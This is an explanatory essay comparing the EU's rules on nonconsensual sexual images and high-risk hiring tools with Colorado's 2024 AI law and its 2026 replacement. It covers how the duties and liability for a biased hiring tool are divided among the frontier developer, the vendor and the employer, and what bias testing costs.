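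The ban on sexual images, in force since 2 December 2026, puts far more of the burden on developers. A company may not put a system on the market if it is meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or if it predictably produces such images without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make such images. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator for ordinary work commits no offence, even if the generator produces a forbidden image by accident.

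Unlike the FTC's argument against Rytr, the EU's ban can apply to a product with thousands of honest uses if its maker didn't take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable misuse. The maximum fine is also higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The ban suits this harm because the developer controls most of the safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering the results, and because such a picture is harmful whoever asks for it. Scoring job applicants on career gaps is different because the developer can't tell which job the tool is being used to fill. The scoring may be a mistake for a warehouse job but relevant for a post that requires ten years of recent practice.

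### Colorado's first law

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems and required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care. It also required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

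The vendor of a hiring tool would have had to summarise its training data for the employer and publish an inventory of its systems' uses. If it discovered a risk of discrimination, it would have had to tell the attorney general and its customers within 90 days, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The employer would have had to check for the same risk in its own assessments. This overlap was deliberate, and meant that either company might have found the gap between men and women.

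Critics said these duties would stifle innovation. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

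### Colorado's replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses personal data to score, rank or recommend people, when its output affects a decision about work, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or public services. It doesn't cover general chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

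The vendor of a hiring tool must give the employer a statement of its intended uses and known harmful ones, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also give notice within a reasonable time of any update likely to affect the results. A change to the model's parameters can count as such an update. (The appliance chain could have used a notice like that before its refund agent became generous, but refunds aren't covered.)

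The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. A rejected applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and may not simply defer to it.

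Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Unlike the 2024 law, the 2026 law does not require companies to search for discrimination. Vendors must disclose the limitations they know about, so a vendor that never compared the scores of men and women has no known gap between them to disclose.

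Colorado's new law is stricter about financial liability, at least for discrimination. A court that hears a claim under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws must divide the fault between deployer and developer. Contract terms that make one of them cover the other's share are void, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the AI system, much as under California's AB 316. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

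If the rejected women win $600,000 and the court finds the vendor 60% at fault, the vendor owes $360,000 and the warehouse company owes $240,000. If the women had sued only the company, and the company had bought the tool for $50,000 a year under the usual liability cap, it would have paid the full $600,000 and recovered at most $50,000 from the vendor. The cap matters much less under the split because the vendor owes its share directly to the women. Kretschmer and colleagues proposed a ban on passing responsibility down the supply chain by contract, and Colorado has now enacted a narrow version.

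The statute doesn't make either company responsible for the other's share beyond what existing law allows, so the women might never receive the $360,000 if the vendor went bankrupt.

### The frontier developer in Colorado

A frontier developer will often have no duties under the Colorado law. The law treats it as the developer of a component only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in covered decisions. It isn't covered if a vendor built its model into a hiring tool without the developer's actual knowledge. A frontier developer that advertises its model for sorting job applications takes on duties and possible liability, but it probably would not if it sold the same model for general use and didn't ask what its customers did with it.

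If the bias came from the model, the court would still divide the fault between the companies the law covers, unless another Colorado law brought the frontier developer into the case. The vendor would pay for a fault it couldn't correct. It could then claim against the frontier developer under their contract, which probably limits the claim to a year's fees.

| | EU, from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 |
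|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Documents the model and agrees in writing to help the vendor | Usually no duties unless it markets the model for such decisions |
| Vendor | Tests for bias before sale, monitors afterwards | Passes on the limitations it knows about and gives notice of important updates |
| Warehouse company | Oversees the tool, tells applicants, reports risks to the vendor and the authority | Tells applicants, explains rejections, offers human review where reasonable |
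| Penalty for each company that breaks its duties | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with lower limits for small firms | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Compensation for the women | Only under other laws | Under existing discrimination law, with fault divided |

The EU's approach is better for finding a flaw early, while Colorado's is better for making a vendor pay. The EU's requirement for a written agreement is the only rule in either law that would probably involve the frontier developer in correcting a flaw. Neither law gives the employer a right to the frontier developer's own tests.

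### Whether the threat of lawsuits is enough

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the replacement weakens the original act less than it appears to. Because developers and deployers can no longer use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination, the law firm thinks they may choose to keep the risk management and assessments that the legislature stopped requiring.

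Liability gives vendors a stronger incentive than employers to test for bias. Suppose each employer using a tool has a 2% chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case, an expected loss of $40,000, and the vendor bears 60% of it. The vendor then expects to lose $24,000 per customer, so a proper bias test that costs $50,000 is worth doing if it has at least three customers. Each employer expects to lose $16,000, so it wouldn't spend $20,000 on its own test.

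If a contract made employers cover all losses, the vendor would expect to lose nothing and would have no reason to test. Each employer would expect to lose $40,000, so it would find its own $20,000 test worthwhile. Together, 100 employers would spend $2 million on information that the vendor could have obtained for $50,000. The ban on such contracts could therefore shift testing to the vendor, even if the vendor charges its customers more to pay for it.

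The weak point is the assumed 2% chance of a successful claim per employer. A woman the tool rejects will get a notice that the company used it, but she can't see that it passed 30% of the men and 18% of the women. Only the company and perhaps the vendor have the data to calculate those rates, and neither has to. If the chance were 0.02% per employer, a vendor with 100 customers would expect to lose $24,000 in total, which is less than the $50,000 cost of the test.

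An assessment requirement, like the one Colorado dropped, can work without a victim discovering the harm, but only if somebody checks the assessments. Many small employers would probably have downloaded a template and filled it in. The warehouse company might fairly have objected that the 2024 law made it write an annual report on a product that only the vendor understood. Requiring only the vendor to test the product and publish the results would have met much of that objection.

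In January 2028 and January 2029, the statute requires the attorney general to tell the legislature how many enforcement actions the office has brought against developers and how many against deployers, and how often each kind of company was given time to correct a violation and failed to. The reporting duty then expires. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first financial year, assuming it would need four-tenths of one extra employee.
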